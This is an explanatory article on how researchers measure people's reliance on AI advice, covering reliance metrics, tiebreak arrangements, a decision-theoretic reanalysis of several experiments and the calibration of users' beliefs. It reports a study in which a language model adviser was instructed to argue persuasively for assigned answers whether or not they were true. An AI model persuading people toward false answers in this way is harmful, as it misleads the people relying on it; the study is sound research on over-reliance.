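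The method assumes that the two groups would have answered alike without advice. Random assignment makes this reasonable on average, but not for a single case with few answers. In the hotel-review data, only five unaided people judged each review, so one person's answer moved the disagreement rate by 20 percentage points. The method also assumes that nobody abandons an answer because the AI agrees with it, since such changes would make acceptance look lower than it is.

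Berger and colleagues set the acceptance rate to zero in two kinds of cases, which adds two opposing biases. The first is when everyone in the unaided group agreed with the AI. Such a case provides no information about acceptance, so counting it as zero lowers the average. The second is when advised people agreed with the AI less than unaided people did. Recording zero instead of a negative value raises the average, because only random increases in agreement then count. Adding up the changes over all cases before dividing by the total potential would avoid both problems.

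We can apply that pooled version to the veterinary radiologists, using the provisional diagnoses as the unaided answers. About 11.6% of the provisional diagnoses disagreed with the AI, compared with 9% of the final diagnoses from radiologists who saw the AI's estimates from the start. This second group therefore gave up roughly a fifth of the disagreements they would otherwise have had, while the sequential group revised 5% of theirs. The estimate is rough because the groups were small and each agreement rate has a standard error of about one percentage point. Still, it suggests that the sequential design can greatly understate how much a product that shows advice from the start would influence the same kind of user.

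Tejeda and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate which individuals rely on the AI too much, which group comparisons can't show. Each participant in their concurrent experiment classified 192 images with advice and 64 without. From the unaided answers, the model estimates each person's skill and each image's difficulty, and so the chance that the person would have been right alone. It then uses the answers they gave with advice to infer how often they switched to the AI's answer. The inferred pattern resembled what the researchers observed directly in the sequential group, where people switched more often when they were unsure and the AI was confident. The model requires some unaided answers for every image, so a company would have to withhold advice on some cases to use it.

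### Combining judgements without giving advice

In Berger and colleagues' tiebreak arrangement, nobody receives advice, and a second person settles disagreements. This arrangement did better than advised people in every dataset, though by only 0.2 points in one. In 16 further comparisons, most of them with people who saw explanations of the AI's answers, it did better in 11, about the same in two, and worse in three.

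All three exceptions came from hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time. In the largest, people who saw the AI's answer with a statement of the AI's accuracy beat the tiebreak arrangement by 6 points. People who saw only the AI's answer did 6.7 points worse than the arrangement, so the statement apparently raised accuracy by nearly 13 points. The AI was right 87% of the time, and people who learned this had good reason to stop trusting their own guesses. On this task, telling people how accurate the AI was helped more than adding an explanation or keeping the judgements independent.

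The overall result also calls into question whether better reliance should be the goal. Trying to improve RAIR and RSR assumes that one person will see the advice and make the decision. Berger and colleagues raised accuracy by changing that arrangement, without anyone becoming better at judging advice. The tiebreaker never sees the AI's answer, so there is no reliance to score. A designer who wants good decisions should therefore compare arrangements on accuracy and cost, and use the reliance scores to find out why an advised person does badly.

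Berger and colleagues compared the tiebreak arrangement with one advised person, not two, which favours the tiebreak arrangement in one respect. The result also depends on how well the tiebreaker performs. Compared with receiving AI advice, average performers did 9.7 points better when a high performer broke their ties, but 3.3 points worse when a low performer did.

The arrangement is also not always better than using the AI alone. It amounts to a majority vote among two people and the AI. If their errors are independent and both people have accuracy h, Berger and colleagues' formula implies that the vote beats the AI only when:

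[h ÷ (1 − h)]² > p ÷ (1 − p)

If the AI is right 80% of the time, each person has to be right more than two-thirds of the time. On the hotel reviews, the formula gives the arrangement an accuracy of about 70%, below the classifier's 87%.

A tiebreaker also doesn't help when the first person and the AI make the same mistake, because the arrangement accepts their shared answer without consulting anyone else. This happened in about 10% of cases across the ten datasets. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of retinal photographs, notes that arbitration can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers don't share them. It recommends developing and testing such systems for how well they complement the readers, as well as for their standalone accuracy. RAIR and RSR give no guidance on this because both leave out shared errors.

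## Two experiments reanalysed against an ideal decision-maker

RAIR and RSR count a wrong final answer as a mistake, even if the person had every reason to choose it. Suppose a loan officer and an AI disagree about an applicant, and everything in the file suggests that the AI is 90% likely to be right. The officer should follow the AI, but one time in ten it will be wrong and the officer's RSR will fall, although the officer could not have known. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman try to avoid this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They use this comparison to reanalyse earlier experiments.

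### Judging by outcome or by available information

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) had already distinguished two standards for judging reliance. The usual one, "outcome-graded" reliance, depends on whether the advice proves right. "Strategy-graded" reliance is appropriate when the person sides with whichever of the two, person or AI, is more likely to be right. In one of the paper's examples, a bank receives two identical loan applications and the AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. To score well by outcome, the loan officer would have to follow the AI on one application and overrule it on the other, with no information to distinguish them.

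The best strategy depends on what the person knows. Someone who knows only the two parties' past accuracy should always side with the more accurate one, and so cannot do better than that party. Someone who can also see details of the case may do better, as photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) illustrates the difference with someone who takes an umbrella on a day that stays dry. Whether this was a mistake depends on the forecast and on how bad each possible error is. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assigns a loss of 100 to getting wet and 50 to carrying an umbrella needlessly. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 50 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and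 100 × p without it, so taking it is better when p is above one-third. Someone who takes it whenever the chance is 40% decides well each time, yet a researcher judging by outcome would call 60% of those decisions wrong.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI advice. Suppose an AI's answer has an 80% chance of being right, a 10% chance of being partly right and a 10% chance of being wrong. If a partly right answer counts as half an error, a user who accepts the answer has an expected over-reliance of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15, even if they had no better option.

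Biswas also simulated 400 users who could solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or check it, and compared their over-reliance with their "regret", which is what they lost by not making the best choice given the true odds. Over-reliance was highest, at 0.280, when the AI was weak and the tasks were hard. Regret was only 0.167 in that case, because working alone would also have gone badly. When the AI was strong and the tasks were hard, over-reliance was 0.119 but regret was 0.441. The simulated users followed rules that Biswas wrote, so the result shows that the two measures can rank situations differently, but not how often this happens with real people.

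Perfect scores on outcome-based measures of reliance don't guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. The AI's explanations let both see at once whether it is right, so they follow it when it is and answer for themselves when it isn't. Alone, one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. With the AI they reach 82% and 55%, a large difference even though they use its advice in the same way.

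Researchers can still use outcome-based measures such as accuracy, RAIR or RSR to compare two groups who judged the same cases with the same information, because luck averages out over many decisions. But it is a mistake to treat the whole gap between a group's score and a perfect score as the users' fault. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) similarly criticises measures that count "incorrect switches".

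### The ideal decision-maker

In the framework, the ideal decision-maker chooses between the person's unaided answer and the AI's in each case. They see everything the person sees, and they also know how often the person and the AI are each right in cases with the same information. A scoring rule sets the value of each result. It can give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or it can penalise some mistakes more than others.

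| Quantity | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level, γ | Disagreement cases where the person adopts the AI's answer ÷ disagreement cases | How often the person switches when the AI disagrees (the switch fraction) |
| Rational baseline, R₀ | The larger of the AI's average score and the unaided person's average score | What the ideal decision-maker gets by choosing one party and following it every time |
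| Rational benchmark, R | Average, over all cases, of the larger of the two answers' expected scores given the information | What the ideal decision-maker gets by choosing case by case |
| Value of complementation, Δ | R − R₀ | The most that anyone can gain by choosing case by case |
| Mis-reliant benchmark, Rₘ | The highest expected score possible at reliance level γ | What the ideal decision-maker gets if they must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did |
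| Reliance loss | (R − Rₘ) ÷ Δ | The cost of following the AI too often or too rarely |
| Discrimination loss | (Rₘ − B) ÷ Δ, where B is the person's actual average score | The cost of following it in the wrong cases |

To find the mis-reliant benchmark, the researcher ranks the disagreement cases by how much better the AI's answer is expected to be than the person's. The ideal decision-maker starts at the top of the list and follows the AI on each case until their reliance level matches the person's.

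The two losses add up to (R − B) ÷ Δ. A total of 0 means the person did as well as anyone could with that information, and a total of 1 means they did no better than the rational baseline. The total can exceed 1, because people can do worse than they would by always following the better party.

Over-reliance here means a reliance level above the ideal decision-maker's, and under-reliance means one below it. Neither term applies to a single decision. The losses measure how much the difference matters. A reliance level well above the ideal can cause almost no loss if, in the extra cases where someone follows the AI, the AI and the person are about equally likely to be right.

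### A worked example

Suppose the loan officer and the AI disagree about 100 applications, 50 from salaried employees and 50 from self-employed people. The AI is right about 90% of the salaried applicants and 20% of the self-employed ones. The officer can see which group each applicant belongs to, but nothing else in the file helps the officer judge who is right.

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on all the salaried applicants and none of the self-employed ones, and gets 45 + 40 = 85 right. Always following the AI gives 45 + 10 = 55, and never following it gives 45. The baseline is therefore 55 and Δ is 30. The table compares the ideal with four other ways of using the advice.

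| Officer's behaviour | Reliance level | Right, of 100 | Mis-reliant benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows on salaried only (ideal) | 50% | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Follows on half of each group | 50% | 50 | 85 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Follows on all salaried and half of self-employed | 75% | 70 | 70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
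| Follows on 40 salaried and 20 self-employed | 60% | 65 | 79 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Always follows | 100% | 55 | 55 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Even the ideal decision-maker accepts 5 wrong answers and rejects 10 right ones. RAIR is 45 ÷ 55 and RSR is 40 ÷ 45, so an officer with this information could reach 1 on both scores only by luck. The ideal reliance level also differs from q, since the AI is right in 55% of the disagreements but the best policy follows it in 50%.

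The officer who follows the AI on half of each group has exactly the right reliance level but still does worse than someone who always follows it. All 35 lost decisions come from poor discrimination. The officer who follows the AI on all the salaried applicants and half of the self-employed ones favours it in the right group, and loses decisions only by relying on it too much. Following it less often on the self-employed applicants would add 15 right decisions.

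The last row shows why a designer should be careful with reliance loss. An officer who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss, because there is only one way to follow it every time, so the framework attributes the whole shortfall to over-reliance. But the officer may never have noticed that the AI does badly on self-employed applicants. If a designer persuaded the officer to follow the AI only half the time, and nothing else changed, the reliance loss would fall from 1 to 0 and the number of right decisions would fall from 55 to 50. Reliance loss measures what a better reliance level would be worth to someone who could pick the right cases, whether or not the officer can.

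The example leaves out cases where the officer's initial answer matched the AI's. If the officer kept those answers, these cases would add the same amount to every score and leave the losses unchanged.

### Hotel reviews: an AI that people could hardly improve on

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports an experiment in which crowd workers were asked to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. Each person saw three training examples, then judged 20 reviews from a set of 320. There were 80 people for each form of assistance. The AI was a simple classifier, and no one worked both with and without it.

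| Assistance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| AI's answer | 61.9% |
| AI's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| AI's answer and a heatmap of influential words | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| AI alone | 87.0% |

Lai and Tan concluded that more information from the AI made people trust it more and decide better. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalyses their experiment and finds that people could have done better still by always following the classifier. Even the rational benchmark was only marginally higher than the classifier's accuracy. The mis-reliant benchmark was below the classifier's accuracy, which means that participants overruled the classifier so often that they would have scored less than it did even if they had chosen the best possible cases to overrule.

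A rough calculation from Lai and Tan's figures shows how this happens. The classifier was wrong on 13% of reviews. If its errors were independent of people's, unaided people would have been right on about half of those, or 6.6% of all reviews, so someone who always knew whom to believe would reach 93.6% accuracy. Participants who saw the heatmap overruled the classifier on 21.3% of reviews. They could have been right to do so on at most 6.6% of reviews, so they were wrong to on at least 14.7%, and their accuracy could not exceed 87 + 6.6 − 14.7 = 78.9%. They actually scored 72.5%, which is 21.1 points below the ideal. Following the classifier too rarely accounts for 14.7 of those points, and overruling it on the wrong reviews accounts for the other 6.4.

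Dividing these by Δ, which is only 6.6 points here, gives a reliance loss of 2.2 and a discrimination loss of 1.0. Both are much larger than the losses in the loan example, partly because Δ is so small. Like the ratios discussed earlier, the two losses become unstable as the denominator shrinks, so comparing them between experiments can be misleading.

Guo's team conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance. A designer who cares only about accuracy would get people to follow the classifier. Lai and Tan did not want that, because they consider full automation unacceptable for tasks such as blocking deceptive information. They describe a trade-off between accuracy and human agency.

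The reanalysis also compares the heatmap with the accuracy statement. Reliance loss was similar, but discrimination loss was smaller with the statement. The reanalysis suggests that the stated accuracy helped people work out when the AI was the better judge. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the statement was the same for every review and so could not show which answers were wrong. It may have helped indirectly, by leading people to overrule the classifier only when they felt sure. But the difference in accuracy was 2.1 points, with a standard error of at least 1.6, so it may also be due to chance.

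It is also unclear whether the statement worked by correcting beliefs. Lai and Tan falsely told other participants that the classifier was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Even those who read "50%" followed it more often than people who got no figure. When Lai and Tan added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed the classifier about 10 percentage points less often, and the effect of the statement largely disappeared.

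### Law-school questions: too much reliance, at little cost

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI alone did better than people who had its help in Lai and Tan's experiment and others like it. They wanted to know whether explanations help when people have more to contribute, so they chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. One of their tasks was a set of 20 logic questions from the LSAT, each with four options. The AI answered 65% of them correctly, and unaided people in a pilot study answered 67% correctly.

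About 100 people took part in each condition. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some saw only these, while others also saw an argument for that answer, arguments for the AI's two most likely answers, or one argument when the AI was confident and two when it was unsure. The researchers wrote the arguments with the help of a test-preparation book because no program could produce good ones at the time.

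People helped by the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but showing them arguments did not improve results significantly over showing the AI's confidence. An argument for the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues saw this as a sign that explanations make people accept advice whether or not it is correct.

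Guo's team confirm that in every condition, participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. But the mis-reliant benchmark was very close to the rational benchmark, so this excess caused little loss. Nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss, meaning that participants followed the AI on the wrong questions. Although they did better than either the human or the AI alone, they achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. None of the explanations significantly reduced either kind of loss.

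One likely reason the over-reliance lowered scores only slightly is that the questions had four options. When the person and the AI give different wrong answers, choosing between them doesn't affect the score. If errors are independent and wrong answers are spread evenly over the options, a perfectly informed decision-maker could follow the AI in 41% to 55% of disagreements and score the same.

The two readings of the experiment lead to different designs. If over-reliance were the main problem, a designer could make users more sceptical of the AI in general. According to the reanalysis, this would help very little, and the designer should instead help people recognise the questions on which the AI tends to fail. The team suggest that explanations should describe when the AI's answers are right, rather than how it reached them.

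That may be difficult. Participants could already see the AI's confidence, which is this kind of information, and Bansal and colleagues give two reasons why it was not enough. When the AI was confident, people had to spot the rare questions on which it was confidently wrong. When it was unsure, doubting it did not help unless they could solve the question themselves. Guo's team also reanalysed Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton's experiment on predicting re-arrest, which the next section describes.

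### When every case is unique

To calculate the rational benchmark, a researcher must estimate how often the AI is right for each combination of information. This is easy in the loan example because there are only two groups of 50 cases each. But hotel reviews are all different, and if each text comes with one correct answer, the text seems to predict that answer perfectly. The "ideal decision-maker" then knows every answer in advance, and the researcher is again judging decisions by their outcomes.

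In the loan example, if the researcher treats each of the 100 applications as unique, the benchmark rises from 85 to 100 and Δ rises from 30 to 45.

| Officer's behaviour | Losses with two groups (reliance, discrimination) | Losses with 100 unique cases (reliance, discrimination) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows on salaried only (ideal) | 0, 0 | 0.11, 0.22 |
| Follows on half of each group | 0, 1.17 | 0.11, 1.00 |
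| Follows on all salaried and half of self-employed | 0.50, 0 | 0.44, 0.22 |
| Follows on 40 salaried and 20 self-employed | 0.20, 0.47 | 0.11, 0.67 |

The officer who made the best possible use of the file now has a total loss of 0.33, all of it unavoidable. The error also overstates the discrimination loss of three of the four officers, so it could exaggerate the main finding about the law-school questions.

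Guo's team recognise this problem and treat the calculation as an upper limit on the benchmark. For a lower limit, they group similar cases into clusters and estimate the AI's accuracy within each one. Larger clusters hide useful details and smaller ones bring back the overfitting, so they choose the number of clusters by testing on data they had set aside. Their main results use the upper limit, but repeating the analysis with clusters led to the same conclusions for both experiments. This makes it more credible that discrimination loss was the larger problem on the law-school questions, though the exact size of each loss remains uncertain.

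### Missing initial decisions

The framework assumes that people form their own answer before they see the AI's. Neither experiment recorded that answer for the people who received advice, so the reanalysis models it using the unaided answers that other people gave to the same cases.

Substituting someone else's unaided answer for a participant's own can make people appear to rely on an AI that they ignore. Suppose a participant never looks at the classifier's advice and decides that a review is genuine. The classifier also calls it genuine, but the substituted answer is "deceptive". The researcher then records a disagreement in which the participant adopted the AI's answer. Unaided people and the classifier agreed on roughly half of the hotel reviews, so a group that ignored the classifier could appear to have a reliance level of up to about 50%. Some of the over-reliance on the law-school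 questions may have arisen in the same way. The participants' actual scores don't have this problem, because calculating them doesn't require unaided answers.

The restriction to two answers suits a choice between "genuine" and "deceptive", but not numerical estimates like those in the jar task, where a compromise can be best. A person who reads an argument for a wrong option may also realise that a third option is right, and so do better than the supposed ideal. Guo's team leave continuous answers to future work.

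### What participants could have known

The ideal decision-maker knows how often the AI is right in each kind of case. Lai and Tan's participants saw three training examples, and only some of them learned the classifier's overall accuracy, so even a perfectly rational participant could not have matched the ideal. Comparing participants with this standard therefore still penalises them for not knowing some things they could not have known, which was the original objection to judging by outcome.

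Hullman and colleagues argue that before researchers blame a poor decision on bias, they should check that a rational participant could have identified the best decision from the information provided. Participants need to know how the researchers will score their answers and have some basis for judging the probabilities, such as a set of past cases with the AI's predictions and the correct results. The team examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those studies gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

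Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment would not meet this requirement, because they told participants how they would earn money but not how accurate the classifier was. Their results still describe what people did, but they can't show that a more rational person would have done something else.

The gap between the benchmark and what users can know is useful to a designer. If users fall short because nobody has told them that the AI does badly on self-employed applicants, the designer can tell them. If they know this and still follow the AI on those applicants, more information about its accuracy is unlikely to help. Neither reliance loss nor discrimination loss distinguishes these two cases. Guo's team acknowledge that discrimination loss can come from users misjudging the AI or themselves, and that a change meant to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

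### Measuring what an explanation or an AI could add

More recent work uses the same ideal decision-maker to estimate, before an experiment, how much people could gain. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) starts from the observation that a program computes an explanation from the case and the AI's answer, so an ideal decision-maker who already has both learns nothing new from it. An explanation can help real people only by helping them use information they already had.

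Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when people can use them to check the AI's answer. Guo and her co-authors disagree, arguing that other kinds of information can be useful too. For example, a warning that a model is unreliable may lead people to make better use of what they know themselves, even though it doesn't reveal any correct answers.

The reanalysis applied this approach to Lai and Tan's hotel-review data and to two further tasks from Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. On the hotel reviews, people who saw the AI's answer without an explanation used only about a fifth of the information that an ideal decision-maker could have drawn from the text. Showing the heatmap raised their accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. On the book and beer reviews, most of the explanations added almost no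 information beyond what people's decisions already reflected, and their effects on accuracy ranged from a 2-point fall to a 1-point rise. A designer could have predicted this by first testing people without explanations.

However, a heatmap that highlighted words at random also raised accuracy on the hotel reviews, by 7 points. Random highlights can't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Lai and Tan found that they made people follow the classifier more often, which probably explains the gain, since the classifier was accurate. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that people have learned to use the information in a case, and a designer would still need to separate the two kinds of loss.

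People may also know things that the data do not record, as when a doctor can see the patient and the AI can't. The benchmark is then too low, and a sensible decision to overrule the AI may look like a mistake. The researchers suggest adding people's unaided decisions to the data. If the benchmark rises, those decisions must contain information that the original data lacked.

The same idea can help a company choose between AI systems. Better test scores show that an AI's answers are more valuable on their own, but *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that assistance depends on the combined value of the AI's information and the person's. In the paper that sets out the umbrella costs, Guo and colleagues tested this with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI models. The models were almost equally accurate, with average errors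 of 14.3% and 14.5%. One of them also used two features of each house that the researchers had disguised with meaningless labels, so its estimates could give people more information they didn't already have.

That model reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points and the other by 6.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap widened to 6.9 versus 5.3 points when the interface highlighted the features that made the AI's prediction most useful to someone who had already made their own estimate. The researchers built the difference between the models into the experiment, so we don't yet know how much such highlights would help with real systems.

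The second reanalysis used data from more than 5,500 people judging whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. People who had seen the AI's predictions reached only about 30%, less than half of what they would have got by copying the predictions.

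## What users said about an AI adviser and what they did

People who know an AI is unreliable may still take too much of its advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues gave an AI adviser a record of being right always, half the time or never. They then recorded whether people took its next piece of advice and what they said about the adviser afterwards. In the first experiment, people adopted the answer of the adviser that had never been right to their final question 61% of the time, but then rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

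### Four experiments with a planted record

In all four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. The questions were hard enough that people in the first experiment got 49% right, no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, GPT-5 in the fourth). The researchers instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer, whether or not it was true. They told participants that the adviser might not always be correct, but didn't mention these instructions.

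The first four conversations established the adviser's record. Regardless of its record, the adviser agreed with the participant in two of them and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, it always disagreed, so the share of participants who adopted its answer is a switch fraction.

The experiments differed in these ways:

- Experiment 1 had 123 students, who learned the correct answer after every conversation.
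- Experiment 2 had 128 students, who never learned the correct answers.
- Experiment 3 had 420 students. Chance decided whether they got this feedback, whether the adviser had always or never been right, and whether they had a conversation or saw a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons.
- Experiment 4 had 263 decision-makers, recruited online, who all got feedback. The adviser was either the language model or another participant, and had been right always or half the time.

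The final question also differed between experiments. In Experiments 1 and 2, people felt unsure of it, with average confidence of 21% and 23%, and the adviser was designed to be right for about half of them. In Experiment 3, it was the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the final advice was always wrong. In Experiment 4, average confidence was 90%, and the advice was again right about half the time.

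| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Switched, adviser always right before | Switched, half right | Switched, never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, language model | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3, language model | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | Not tested | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | Not tested | 16% |
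| 4, language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4, another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

The adviser's record made a large difference when people got feedback and no significant difference when they didn't. Experiment 3 gives the best evidence, because the researchers assigned feedback at random. In Experiment 4, people adopted the language model's answer in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had built up a good record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in such systems starts high and that users lose it when they see errors.

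A good record did little to help the human advisers, perhaps because their explanations undermined it. Even when they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the language model. For example, one told a participant that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

### Was it a mistake to follow the adviser that was never right?

Only one set of whole-number counts fits the percentages published for Experiment 1, and those counts show how often people adopted right and wrong advice on the final question.

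| Adviser's record | Reliability rating, of 7 | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Accuracy before and after the final advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 15 of 16 | 23 of 24 | 60%, then 40% |
| Half right | 3.9 | 20 of 23 | 15 of 21 | 48%, then 59% |
| Never right | 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 12 of 16 | 44%, then 39% |

Of the 22 people who followed the never-right adviser, 12 turned out to be wrong, as did 10 of the 14 who overruled it. These numbers are too small to show that following the adviser was better, and the study's design gave neither choice an advantage, since the final advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

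Outcomes are an even worse guide to whether people relied sensibly on the adviser in the group where it had answered all four earlier questions correctly. Nearly all of them followed it, and their accuracy fell by 20 points. They had good reason to follow it, given its record and their doubts about their own answers. They couldn't have known that the researchers had cut its accuracy to 50% for the last question.

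To judge the never-right group by the information they had, we need to compare how likely they were to be right with how likely the adviser was. Jones and colleagues treat a confidence of 0% as a coin toss and 100% as certainty, so the average confidence of 21% corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right. From this they set a chance baseline of 40%, the share of people who would switch if they picked an answer at random in proportion to their confidence. The observed share, 61%, is significantly higher. The baseline can help detect persuasion, but it isn't a standard for good decisions, because someone who thinks their own answer is 60% likely to be right does best to keep it every time, unless the advice gives them a reason to change.

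The adviser's record gave them no such reason. A simple rule for estimating a success rate from a few trials is to add one success and one failure to the count. For an adviser with no successes in four trials, this gives 1/6, or 17%. If an adviser is wrong that often, its disagreement is evidence in favour of your own answer. If the person's errors and the adviser's were independent, a person who was 60% sure should have become about 88% sure when the adviser disagreed. Instead, the group's confidence moved an average of 19 points towards the adviser's answer.

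Most participants had presumably used a chatbot before, though, and four errors need not outweigh that experience. Suppose someone expected the adviser to be right 90% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it answer nine out of ten questions correctly. After four errors their estimate would fall to 9/14, or 64%, which is still slightly above their confidence in their own answer, so they would be right to follow the adviser. After a fifth error it would be 9/15, or 60%, and neither choice would be clearly better. Participants had also just learned that two answers they had felt very sure of were wrong, which gave them a reason to doubt themselves. Following the adviser was therefore a mistake for anyone who judged it mainly on the four conversations, but some people could defend it.

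In this experiment, the arguments people heard for the adviser's answers did not help them decide which answers to accept, though a good argument can be worth accepting from a poor source. Across all three groups, people adopted the adviser's answer 76% of the time when it was true and 82% when it was false.

The timing and wording of the rating question also help reconcile the low rating with the high switch fraction. People rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation only after the final conversation, when they had also seen whether the final advice was right. The rating therefore doesn't record what they believed when they made the decision. They earned nothing extra for right answers, and may have imagined higher stakes in a "real situation".

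Users' behavior in the earlier conversations is more informative. When the never-right adviser disagreed with them, the share who adopted its answer fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. The share rose again on the final question, where they felt unsure of their own answer. They had apparently learned to discount the adviser, but their low opinion of it helped them less when they had little confidence in their own answer.

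### Noticing errors without changing course

In Experiment 2, where nobody learned the correct answers, people's opinions of the adviser reflected its accuracy slightly better than their decisions did. On a seven-point scale of how often the adviser had been wrong, they rated the adviser that was always right 3.0 and the other two 4.0. But they switched equally often in all three groups.

In the first four conversations, which covered questions they felt sure about, people adopted 83% of the always-right adviser's contrary answers but only 53% of the never-right adviser's. Yet they did not think less of the never-right adviser for its errors. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. People may also have based their ratings on how often they had disagreed with the adviser. If so, their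 behaviour shaped their belief about the adviser, and a designer who corrected that belief would not necessarily change what they did next.

People were better at telling good advice from bad when they were more confident in their first answer. Jones and colleagues combined 677 disagreements between people and the language model, using only conversations in which the model's past record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. They estimate that the model persuaded people who were 50% confident only about one percentage point more often when it argued for the truth than when it argued against it. Among people who were 90% confident, the difference was about 17 points, mainly because people who were right were harder to persuade when they were more confident.

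But confidence alone was a poor guide, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. This matters for judging Experiment 3, where every switch on the final question was an error by outcome. People who had seen the adviser get all four answers right, and had just gotten two of their own wrong, had good reason to follow it even when they felt sure. With feedback, 67% of them did, compared with 21% of those whose adviser had always been wrong. Feedback moved people in the direction their information supported, but a measure such as RSR would show only that the adviser that had always been right misled more of them.

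### The belief that a decision needs

Most attempts to correct users' beliefs about an AI tell them its overall accuracy. A user deciding whether to follow contrary advice instead needs q, the chance that the AI is right when the two disagree. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the user is right 60% of the time, and the user's and AI's errors on two-answer questions are independent, q is two-thirds. A user who correctly believes the AI is 75% accurate, and applies that figure to disagreements, overestimates q by about eight percentage points.

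If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this gap doesn't affect the decision, because the user only needs to know whether they or the AI are more likely to be right. But suppose adopting a wrong answer does 7 units of harm and rejecting a right one does 3. The expected harm is then 7 × (1 − q) for following the AI and 3 × q for overruling it, so following is better only when q is above 70%. A user who relies on the 75% figure will follow the AI, with an expected harm of 2.33 per disagreement, when overruling it would reduce that to 2.

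The table compares this user with two others, for whom both kinds of mistake are equally bad. All three know they are right 60% of the time.

| | AI's accuracy | User's belief about it | AI right in disagreements | Threshold for following | User's choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large error in belief | 95% | 65% | 93% | 50% | Follow | Follow |
| Small error in belief | 62% | 58% | 52% | 50% | Overrule | Follow |
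| No error, but the wrong number | 75% | 75% | 67% | 70% | Follow | Overrule |

The first user underestimates the AI's accuracy by 30 points and still makes the best choice. The second user's estimate is off by only 4 points, but it leads to the wrong choice because the estimate and the AI's true accuracy fall on opposite sides of the user's own accuracy of 60%. A designer who scored calibration would concentrate on the first user, whose choice would not improve with a better estimate.

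However, the second user's mistake leads to only two fewer right answers in 100 cases, since always following the AI would give 62 and never following it gives 60. With equal stakes, a user who knows their own accuracy can never lose more accuracy this way than the size of their error about the AI's accuracy. Small errors in belief can reverse many decisions without doing much damage, so counting the reversals would exaggerate the harm.

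### Correcting people's view of their own skill

The comparison also depends on the user's own accuracy, which people often misjudge. He and colleagues, whose logic questions came up in the first section, tried to correct this with a tutorial between two sets of six questions. Participants in the tutorial answered four more questions, saw the correct answers, and read explanations of any mistakes they had made. After each set of six, they estimated how many they had got right with the AI's help.

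Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. How they used the advice depended on whether they had originally overestimated or underestimated their score.

| Group | RAIR before and after | RSR before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had overestimated their score | 0.24, then 0.36 | 0.29, then 0.52 | 46%, then 51% |
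| Had underestimated their score | 0.68, then 0.45 | 0.72, then 0.30 | 73%, then 55% |

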